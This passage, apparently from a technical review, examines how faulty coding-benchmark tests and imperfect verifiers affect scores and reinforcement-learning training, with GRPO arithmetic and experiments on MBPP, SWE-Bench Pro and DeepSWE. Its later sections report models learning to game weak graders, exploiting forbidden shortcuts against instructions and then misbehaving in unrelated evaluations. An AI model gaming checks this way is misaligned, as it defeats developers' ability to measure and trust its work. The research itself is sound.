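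The SWE-Bench Pro Verified project started from public complaints. Aggarwal and Hu report that its developers collected 119 tasks that people had identified as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Weak tests can therefore have been the main reason for at most 27 revisions. People have a reason to complain when a benchmark rejects a patch they believe is correct, but much less reason to investigate a patch it accepts, so this collection is also likely to contain few false passes.

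#### Datacurve's audit of graded attempts

Datacurve avoided this bias by reviewing both passing and failing attempts. In May 2026 the startup drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and ran each three times with ten model configurations. An AI judge then decided whether each patch solved its task. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

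This wording suggests that 8.5% is the share of wrong patches that pass. Noqta (2026) instead takes it as the share of passing patches that are wrong. Datacurve also found that about 32% of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts were incorrect, which fits neither reading. The two figures add up to roughly that total only if both are shares of all attempts.

On that reading, the tests lowered the average score by 15.5 points, and the false-pass rates are higher than the 8.5% suggests. For example, if half the attempts passed, 17% of the passes would be wrong (8.5 out of 50). Correct attempts would make up 65.5% of the total, and about a quarter of the incorrect 34.5% would have passed.

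Datacurve has a commercial interest in the comparison because its own benchmark, DeepSWE, competes with SWE-Bench Pro. It released the audit along with the benchmark, and published the tasks, the attempts and the grading software for others to check. An AI judge gave the verdicts, and with 30 tasks per benchmark, a few unusual tasks could shift the rates considerably. VentureBeat reports that some agents passed by copying the fix from the project's history, so some of the 8.5% may be copied fixes rather than wrong code.

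Other checks give partial support. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a single AI audit to rate how strong the tests in DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro were and whether they avoided depending on implementation details. The audit kept 110 of 113 DeepSWE tasks but only 461 of 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. However, in *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each DeepSWE reference solution through its task's verifier and found that four of the 113 failed, then failed again when rerun separately. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were flaky or the environment had changed.

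### Measuring false rejections

False rejections are harder to prove than false passes. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong, so somebody has to judge it against an informal description of the task.

Aggarwal and Hu asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the codebase and have read the task but not the tests or the gold patch, and to judge whether every correct fix by such developers would pass. A task counted as overly strict only if both models answered no. In one example, Django crashed when a web form supplied an enormous year. The task was only to stop the crash, but the test requires the exact text `0-0-0`. It therefore rejects a patch that returns the submitted date, as Django already did for other invalid dates.

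The two models flagged 100 of 112 tasks that people had identified as too strict, and 4 of 94 that appeared fair. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and re-graded 2,186 patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. All of these patches had failed the original tests, and 61% passed the loosened tests. Counting those that passed as resolved would add 33 to 60 tasks to each system's total and raise its score by up to 12 percentage points.

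Some of the 61% may be wrong patches that the looser tests let through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. The much higher rate on flagged tasks is good evidence that many of their tests were too strict, but it doesn't show that every patch that passed the looser tests was correct.

Zhang and colleagues required more direct evidence when they audited 2,265 training tasks from SWE-Gym. They called a test too strict only after an AI agent had written an alternative fix and run it to confirm that the test rejected it. AI models still judged whether the alternative was reasonable. Zhang and colleagues usually tried to repair such a task by adding the missing requirement to its description, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed both a check for leaked solutions and a second audit.

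### When the two errors cancel

Suppose a system submits one patch for each of 100 tasks, and 60 of the patches are correct. Overly strict tests reject 10 of the correct patches, and weak tests accept 10 of the wrong ones. The score is still 60%, the same as the share of correct patches, but the tests misjudged 20 of the 100 patches.

Correcting only one kind of error would make this score less accurate. Fixing all the strict tests but none of the weak ones would raise it to 70%, and doing the reverse would lower it to 50%. Audits that start from failures or complaints mostly lead to fixes to strict tests, so a benchmark can become fairer to correct patches while its scores move further above the true rate.

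Wrong passes and wrong failures may also partly cancel out in SWE-bench Verified scores. Stronger tests from Yu and colleagues turned about 73 passes per system into failures, and relaxed tests from Aggarwal and Hu turned about 44 failures per system into passes. Both studies used the 30 highest-ranked submissions, though not necessarily the same ones. If all these changes were correct, the average score would fall by only about 6 points, even though about 117 of each system's 500 verdicts (23%) had been wrong. Both counts are probably too high, because stronger tests reject some valid patches and relaxed tests accept some wrong ones.

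## How a false pass enters a training update

A wrong patch that passes and a correct patch that fails can offset each other in a benchmark score, but not in training, where each verdict changes how likely the model is to repeat that particular rollout. A false pass makes a wrong solution more likely, and rejecting a correct solution to another task does not undo that.

How much more likely depends on the training algorithm. A common one is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares rollouts on the same task with one another. The model makes a group of rollouts, and the verifier gives each one a reward, r, of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage, A, for each rollout:

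A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes the steps of a rollout more likely if the advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The change is larger when A is further from zero, although most versions limit the size of a single update. All the steps in a rollout share the same advantage, so a false pass reinforces the mistake along with the sound steps.

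### Three groups of eight rollouts

The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight.

| Rollouts in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | A for passes | A for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct passes, 2 false passes, 4 failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 false passes, 5 failures | 0.375 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 8 passes | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the first group, all four programs that pass get +1, although two of them are wrong. If the tests had caught those two, the correct programs would have got +1.73 and all the wrong ones −0.58. The false passes are therefore rewarded, and they also make the update reinforce the correct programs less.

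The second group contains no correct program. Accurate tests would have failed all eight rollouts, and the model would not have changed. The weak tests pass three of them, so the update makes those three wrong programs more likely relative to the other five.

When all eight rollouts pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. If three of those passes are false, training with accurate tests would have made the model less likely to produce those three patches.

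*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when k of G rollouts pass, the update on a task scales with √(k(G − k))/G. This is largest when half the rollouts pass and zero when all of them get the same reward. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, another variant, discards groups with identical rewards. Both variants use only the rewards, so a false pass counts the same as a correct one.

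False passes have the most influence on hard tasks. If each rollout has a 2% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being a false pass, at least one rollout passes in 44% of groups of eight. In about two thirds of those groups, every pass is false. A lone false pass among seven failures gets an advantage of +2.65, more than twice that of each pass in the second group.

### Random errors and Youden's index

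Most theory about faulty verifiers assumes random errors. A wrong solution passes with probability f and a correct one with probability s, regardless of what the code looks like or how earlier attempts were graded. If a share c of the model's solutions is correct, the average reward is f + (s − f)c, the same formula as for a benchmark's pass rate. The average reward therefore still rises with the share of correct solutions as long as s is greater than f.

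Statisticians call the difference s − f Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that accept correct and wrong solutions equally often. If J is negative, wrong solutions pass more often than correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that, under this assumption, GRPO gives correct rollouts an advantage that is on average J/σ higher than that of wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If s is 95%, f is 30% and the model is right 60% of the time, then J is 0.65, σ is 0.46 and the gap is about 1.4. This is roughly 70% of the gap with perfect tests, which would be about 2.0.

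From this gap, Rad and colleagues derived how quickly the share of correct solutions changes during training. In a simple version with one kind of correct solution and one kind of wrong solution:

rate of change of c = η × (J/σ) × c²(1 − c)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether c rises or falls. If J is positive, c rises towards 100%. If J is zero, c has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, c falls towards zero. The researchers use the phrase "rate, not fate" to summarise the result that random errors slow training without changing where it ends when J is positive.

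The formula also gives no progress when c is zero, because training can't reinforce a correct solution that the model never writes. The end point does change if developers add a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The model then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance, and a smaller J leaves it with more wrong solutions.

#### Testing the theory on Python problems

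To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. They flipped the tests' verdicts at random, independently for each rollout. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs of 1,410 updates each.

| Wrong solutions accepted (f) | Correct solutions accepted (s) | J | Accuracy after training |
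|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 30% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero fits the theory well. The claim that noise affects only speed remains unproven, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The training software also gave no reward to answers that ran over the length limit, which could have lowered J further and may have contributed to the collapse at −0.1.

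With J at 0.3 in both cases, false passes did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this with their results for late training, but those results suggest the opposite. When nearly every solution is correct, the remaining errors disappear faster if the tests never reject correct code. The formula for the advantage gap explains the difference better. When 12.8% of solutions are correct, J/σ is about 1.6 with false rejections alone and 0.7 with false passes alone, because frequent false passes make the rewards vary more. False passes should therefore slow training most when the model is weak.

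#### Flipping whole groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training could tolerate substantial random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed, with a small penalty for answers that contained no code block. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they randomly decided whether to reverse every test result for all 16 rollouts.

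Late in training, the average score on 90 validation problems was 89.0% at an error rate of zero. It stayed within one percentage point of that at every rate tried up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The best scores in each run fell by 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. The estimates are uncertain, and at 20% the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Papers that cite this work, including Zhang, often give the tolerable rate as 15%.

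Reversing every reward in a group is an unusually mild error. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage but not its size, so correct and wrong programs in the same group still get different advantages. If this happens to 15% of groups, 85% of the updates point in the right direction and 15% point in the opposite direction, so the average update is 70% as large as the correct one.

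Errors in single rollouts do put correct and wrong programs together, and they did more damage. Reversing 10% of rollouts lowered the best score by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 points for GLM4 9B. Reversing single test results at the same rate lowered it by 4.6 and 3.0 points, respectively. Each comparison rests on only one or two noisy runs.

Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues on mathematics problems. Reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

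### Why persistent false passes don't average out

Except for flaky tests, ordinary tests give the same program the same result every time. Zhang therefore describes natural false passes as persistent, meaning that a wrong program that passes once is rewarded every time the model writes it. A gap in the tests can cause only false passes, because it never makes correct code fail.

Suppose a model solves a task correctly in 20% of its rollouts, makes one particular mistake in 24%, and writes other wrong programs in the remaining 56%. The tests always accept the correct solution and that one mistake, and always reject the rest. The tests therefore pass 30% of the wrong programs and all of the correct ones, so f is 30%, s is 100% and J is 0.7. If the same error rates came from random errors, the theory would predict that the model eventually gets everything right.

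With persistent errors, the particular mistake gets the same reward as the correct solution, so training eliminates only the programs that fail. Once those are gone, every remaining wrong program passes, which raises f to 100% and reduces J to zero. If the correct solution and the accepted mistake kept their original proportions, 45% of the rollouts would be correct at the end.

The full model that Rad and colleagues analyse suggests a worse result, because when several approaches earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start gradually replaces the others. If all the correct solutions in the example take the same approach, the mistake is slightly more common than that approach and would eventually replace it. Random errors don't have this effect, because no wrong program earns more than another.

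An AI model used as a verifier can also make errors that depend on the code. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with an AI judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. Qwen3 8B peaked at 87.1% when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Qwen3 8B may have learned to write code that the smaller judge scored too highly, but each judge was used in only one run, and the researchers caution that the scores don't identify the cause.

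### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building faulty verifiers with known rules. They call an error systematic if it depends on the question and the answer, not only on whether the answer is correct. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so their rates can change during training.

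The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers could always check the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for up to 500 updates, sampling four rollouts per problem. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier.

| Error in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false rejections, at 20% or 50% | Mostly slower training, with similar final accuracy |
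| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower training, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

When near misses were accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose to nearly 100% by about the 50th update. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from. They stopped improving but kept the skill they had gained.

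The two words had different effects because the models learned the pattern of behaviour that came with each one. "Certainly" came before otherwise ordinary working. "Python" led the model to write a short program and then invent its output, since it couldn't run code. One such answer to the problem above was −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the accurate verifier.

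Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with different three-token phrases to find what determined the outcome. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were more accurate than average. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while common phrases associated with correct answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly disappeared before doing harm.

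The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well training ended. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it ended worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided rule probably teaches the model to give answers that are too high or too low. A verifier that rejected every answer written in English started with a false-rejection rate close to 100%, but this only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

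Using an accurate verifier for one update in ten prevented most of the harm in the runs that had levelled off. To prevent collapse, it had to be used for one update in two, and even then the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct working.

### From random errors to real tests

Real tests accept some wrong programs every time and never accept others, which violates the assumption that every wrong solution has the same, independent chance of passing on each attempt. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots", so their results can't show that a benchmark or training collection with 15% false passes is safe to train on.

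A positive average J gives limited reassurance because it can hide tasks whose tests don't separate right from wrong at all. The contest tests that Shi and colleagues examined accepted 95.5% of correct programs and 17.9% of wrong ones, and the difference between those rates gives a J of about 0.78. J is close to zero on tasks like the two that Rajan found with tests only for unrelated work, however good the tests for other tasks are.

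Persistent false passes don't necessarily ruin training, even though the assumption fails. Egashira and colleagues built rules that applied to every problem, so a model that learned one trick could earn the reward on all of them. A gap in ordinary tests is usually specific to one task. Omitting `str()` from the Django password passes that task's tests, but it earns nothing on a task about charts or file formats. Updates from tasks with sound tests may also correct what the model learned from false passes, much as the accurate verifier did in the arithmetic experiment.

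Real tests could still reward a general habit if many of them share the same gap. For example, if most tests use only ordinary inputs, a model may learn to write code that doesn't handle unusual ones. Such code solves much of the problem, so its closest parallel in the arithmetic experiment is the near misses, which led to a plateau rather than a collapse. The parallel is loose because that experiment used small models, simple sums and planted errors.

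Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends more on whether a model can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs. But their evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The theory and the experiments with planted errors cannot show how much harm natural false passes do, so Zhang trained models on MBPP's own weak tests.

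## Training on weak tests: the experiments

The usual argument against training on weak tests is that they reward wrong code and therefore make models worse. It depends on four premises:

1. The model writes wrong programs that the tests accept.
2. Those programs earn a substantial share of the rewards.
3. The rewards lead the model to write wrong programs more often than it would after training on better tests.
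4. The model makes the same kinds of error on tasks it didn't train on.

Zhang examined these premises by running the same training with two sets of tests, as Rajan had suggested in an audit. Many wrong programs earned rewards under the weaker tests, but their share of the rewarded programs did not grow during training. Accuracy on new tasks was almost the same with either set of tests. However, the models were very small and the training was short.

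### The same training with two sets of tests

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. In five runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the task's original tests, about 3 per task. In another five, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. The tasks, prompts and settings were the same in both groups. Every run had 400 updates, and the five runs in each group used different random seeds. Zhang then repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B.

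Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each task and measured the task's leakiness, which is the share of programs passing the original tests that then failed the extra ones. By this measure, 77 of the training tasks were leaky and 173 were clean. Zhang evaluated every model on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks, using the extra tests for scoring.

Zhang preregistered the main comparisons by fixing the measures and thresholds before any training results existed. This prevents a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking one. Zhang chose the other analyses after seeing the data, so their results are exploratory and need more caution.

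### Where the rewards went

In a preregistered test, a task's leakiness before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of its rewarded rollouts that failed the extra tests, and 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. These apparent false passes made up 45.9% of rewarded rollouts on leaky tasks, 2.1% on clean tasks, and about 15% over all tasks.

The prediction can fail on tasks that the model rarely passes. Zhang had rated one training task as clean, but more than half of its rewarded rollouts were apparent false passes. Only one of the task's 16 sampled programs had passed the original tests, so the rating was based on that one program.

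Some apparent false passes are correct programs that a faulty extra test rejects. Zhang first planned to check only small samples by hand, but in a sample of 24, eight verdicts depended on flaws in the tests. In a second sample of 20 programs labelled as wrong, further evidence overturned six labels. Zhang therefore wrote rules for distinguishing wrong programs from those rejected by faulty tests and applied them to all 2,821 apparent false passes from the Qwen runs.

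This exploratory audit confirmed 1,342 of the programs (47.57%) as wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. Earlier versions of the rules had given 68.84% and then 59.91%. Each revision could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong, so the final figure is the most cautious of the three. But the size of the changes shows how much the result depends on judgment, and one person made every ruling.

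One of the faulty tasks is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its record whenever a run ends, so the tests require 0 for `Aaa`, although the right answer is 1. Of the task's 102 extra tests, 48 require a wrong answer. Another task is to check whether brackets are balanced, and its extra tests include an empty string, which the description doesn't cover. Of the 81 programs that the tests rejected, 60 failed only on the empty string.

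Problems like these seem to be concentrated in a few tasks. The share confirmed as wrong is 81% when every task counts equally, compared with 47.57% when every program counts equally.

About 7% of all rewards in the Qwen runs went to programs confirmed to be wrong. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover programs that passed both sets of tests.

The other two models gave similar results. The first two rows of the table are preregistered and the last two are exploratory.

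| | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and rewarded false passes | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false passes on leaky tasks, as a share of rewarded rollouts | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Apparent false passes confirmed as wrong | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Groups with a pass in which every pass was false | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

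The 62.78% figure for Llama is the least reliable in the audit, because Zhang examined those programs less closely and 9.3% of the failures came from code with invalid syntax.

In the groups in the last row, the GRPO update reinforces only false passes. These made up about one in eight of the groups that contained a pass. The figures count every program that failed the extra tests as a false pass, so some of those programs were probably correct.

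### Whether the errors spread

The share of rewarded rollouts that were false passes did not clearly rise during training for any of the models. It should have risen if the rewards had taught the models to rely on weak tests. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

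The errors were also present before training. For 11 tasks on which false passes persisted, Zhang identified the typical wrong output and sampled new programs from the three models as they were before reinforcement learning. On 9 of the 11 tasks, that output was at least as common among false passes before training as after. Combining the three models' samples in other ways gives 7 or 10 tasks. Zhang also searched the false passes for signs of deliberate cheating and found none. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single program that passed the tests.

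Zhang concludes that training on the weak tests selected errors the models already made and didn't introduce new ones. The evidence fits this conclusion, but there can still be some harm even if the share of passes that are false stays constant, because a model that passes more often then also writes more false passes. In longer runs with Llama, false passes rose as a proportion of all rollouts under one estimation method, but not clearly under another. Better tests might have lowered this proportion.

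A direct comparison on the training tasks suggests that any such difference was small. In the Qwen runs rewarded by the original tests, 50.0% of rollouts passed both the original and the extra tests, while in the runs rewarded by the extra tests, 50.4% passed the extra tests.

#### Doubling the length of training

Because a trend might take more than 400 updates to appear, Zhang preregistered a second experiment with new runs of 800 updates for DeepSeek and Llama, using three seeds for each set of tests. The results would have counted as growth if the share of groups in which every pass was false had risen, if that share had been higher in the second half than in the first, and if at least one other measure had agreed. None of these conditions held for either model.

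The result is much stronger for DeepSeek than for Llama. The DeepSeek runs would probably have revealed a rise of about 3.4 percentage points over the 800 updates, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about 4 points roughly 63% of the time. All the runs used the same 250 training tasks, so they can't show whether the result holds for other tasks.

### The effect on new tasks

After 400 updates, Qwen models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks than those trained with the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). This gap was the main preregistered result. Zhang gives its upper bound as 0.75 points, well below the preregistered margin of 1.5 points, and five other ways of calculating the bound gave at most 1.07.

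The models did not get worse after training with either set of tests. Qwen's scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. Weak tests can therefore be called worse only in the sense that the models learned less than they would have with better tests.

The margin of 1.5 points is generous compared with the average gain from training, which was only about 2 points over all held-out tasks. A loss of that size would have cancelled most of the gain, and even the upper bound of 0.75 points is more than a third of it. The result rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but weak tests could still have reduced a small improvement substantially.

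Including HumanEval may also make the effect look smaller, because the models were trained only on MBPP tasks. Zhang's separate results for leaky and clean held-out tasks imply a gap of about 0.6 points on MBPP alone. Most of that gap came from the 47 held-out tasks with leaky original tests. On those tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82).

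This exploratory result is fragile. Five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and many other reasonable ways of dividing the tasks would have given weaker evidence. For DeepSeek, the difference was 1.39 points in the opposite direction. There is no reliable evidence that weak tests did particular harm on similar new tasks.

A developer could not have seen any of this from the rewards. During training, the Qwen models earned 8.37 points more reward from the original tests than from the extra tests, with no matching gain in ability. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that even a complete record of training does not help detect the errors that a verifier accepts. To detect them, somebody has to judge some of the answers independently.

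### What the small scale leaves open

Zhang's totals imply that each run of 400 updates produced only 6,400 rollouts, or 800 groups of eight, so each of the 250 tasks came up about three times. Doubling the length of training raised this to about six. An incorrect patch that kept passing the tests therefore had few chances to be rewarded. If repeated rewards gradually make one mistake dominate the attempts at a task, these experiments may have been too short to show it.

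The extra tests also wrongly reject some correct programs, which could have held back the models trained on them and made the gap look smaller. But Zhang also used extra tests to score the held-out tasks, which could favour models that had learned the same conventions during training and make the gap look larger. The sizes of both effects are unknown.

Weak tests may also do less harm when the tasks are short functions. A small function offers few ways to pass the tests while leaving much of the work undone, whereas a repository task may involve several files and many kinds of existing behaviour. Zhang makes no claim about longer tasks or larger models.

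Larger models may also make errors that are harder to recognise. In a separate exploratory study, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimate the chance that programs were correct, without running them. It gave a correct program a higher estimate than a false pass about 89% of the time for the small models' programs and 62% of the time for its own, where guessing would give 50%. Another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 79% on the small models' programs and 64% on its own. Both models scored about 59% on each other's programs, so a bias towards their own programs doesn't seem to explain the lower scores. The small and large models' programs came from separate samples, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

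### Models that learned to exploit the grader

Other experiments have found much larger effects when a model could learn a shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, states which ones travel east, and asks for a general rule that explains this, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The weaker of two verifiers checked only whether an answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model could pass by restating the directions without finding a rule.

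The stronger verifier renamed the trains and checked the answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but an answer that refers to particular trains by name fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 updates, one with each verifier, and measured both copies with both verifiers.

When the model was trained with the weaker verifier, that verifier's reward and the stronger verifier's score agreed until about the 250th update. After that, the reward kept rising while the score levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. The model trained with the stronger verifier showed almost no gap. There was only one run with each verifier, but the gap is large, and the runs differed only in how the reward was determined.

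Helff and colleagues also found these shortcuts in finished models. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only the weaker check, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gave none. The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, although they had to infer how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models is cleaner, because Olmo 3.1 had the same training as Olmo 3 plus more reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 gave no such answers, and Olmo 3.1 gave 13.

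#### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this finding at the UK AI Security Institute. They used four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families because Anthropic had not released its models or training environments.

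Golechha and colleagues deliberately made programming tasks vulnerable to three kinds of cheating. In one version, the researchers described these weaknesses in the prompt and instructed the models not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them anyway in most settings. In another version, instead of describing the weaknesses in the prompt, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

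The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating. After training on the documents, one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average, mainly because its rate was 65% in one evaluation, Frame Colleague. Most other runs had much lower averages. When the researchers combined the documents with the descriptions in the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than before.

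Learned cheating may not explain all of the increase in misbehaviour, because training on the documents had already raised the rate in two of the four models before reinforcement learning started. The reproduction confirms that models can learn to cheat in this setting, but it only partly supports a general link between cheating and other misbehaviour.

#### Why honest false passes are different

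*The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a kind of false pass in which the model actively exploits a weakness in the tests. A hack earns the same reward as an honest mistake that passes, but the reward reinforces different behaviour.

In the reproduction by Golechha and colleagues, the models were given text about the forbidden shortcuts, and in one version the prompt told them not to use these shortcuts. Rewarding a model for using them anyway reinforces a tendency to act against instructions, which could plausibly affect its behaviour elsewhere. By contrast, a model that fails to handle an unusual input was still attempting the task as instructed. Zhang similarly argues that natural false passes lack the cheating on which the wider misbehaviour seems to depend, but adds that the MBPP experiment did not test this explanation.

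The shortcut that Helff and colleagues studied is closer to a false pass in ordinary code, because it doesn't interfere with the grader. But it works on every puzzle, and in that way resembles the errors that Egashira and colleagues planted in their arithmetic verifiers. Exploiting a gap in ordinary tests usually earns reward on only one task.

### Errors that pay on one task or on many

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether this difference could explain the conflicting results. They trained a tiny language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, but kept the total number of accepted wrong answers constant.

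Before this training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO, the share fell by about 10 percentage points when the accepted wrong answers were all different and rose by about 66 points when they were all the same.

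The number of problems that share an error makes a difference because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose one problem accepts the wrong answer 54 and the others reject it. Each time the model answers 54 to another problem and gets no reward, the update makes 54 less likely in general, including on the problem that accepts it. If every problem accepts 54, there are no such updates. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared an error no longer made a difference.

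Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang may have seen no growth because the gaps in MBPP's tests are specific to each task, while other studies used shortcuts that work on every task. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Their model predicts that errors accepted on only one task should decline, but Zhang found a slight decline for DeepSeek and none for Qwen. The direction of the change also depended on the size of each update, and with very large updates even these task-specific errors became more common. Li and colleagues have not tested the explanation on a full-sized language model.

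Some real test sets have the same gap across many tasks. The tests in CodeContests rarely use inputs large enough to expose a slow program, so programs with the same inefficiencies can pass on many problems. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared models trained on these tests with models trained on CodeContests+, which has fewer tests but a much wider range of input sizes. On hard problems from LiveCodeBench, failures for exceeding resource limits were at 28.9% after training on CodeContests and 15.8% after training on CodeContests+.

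This is better evidence of harm on new tasks than Zhang's experiment provides, and it concerns programs that don't exploit the tests. It doesn't show that the weaker tests made the model's programs slower than before, because they may only have failed to correct a habit that the better tests removed. Either way, a developer choosing between the two sets of tests would get faster programs by training on the better one.

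### Larger models and repository tasks

Better tests have generally helped in experiments that train larger models on contest problems. *CodeContests+* reports a benefit in reinforcement learning that started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on problems with about 200 tests each, designed to expose hidden errors, and credits the lower rate of false passes with making training more robust. Stronger tests also helped a smaller model in experiments by He and colleagues, but those tests rejected fewer correct programs too. Because improved contest tests often change the rates of both false passes and wrongful rejections, gains like these don't necessarily measure the harm done by false passes alone.

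For repository tasks, the experiment closest to Zhang's is in *Arctic-SWE*. Liu and colleagues trained models on the same 4,889 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, using either the original tests or strengthened ones. They see the results as evidence that the original tests reward behaviour that transfers less well to new tasks.

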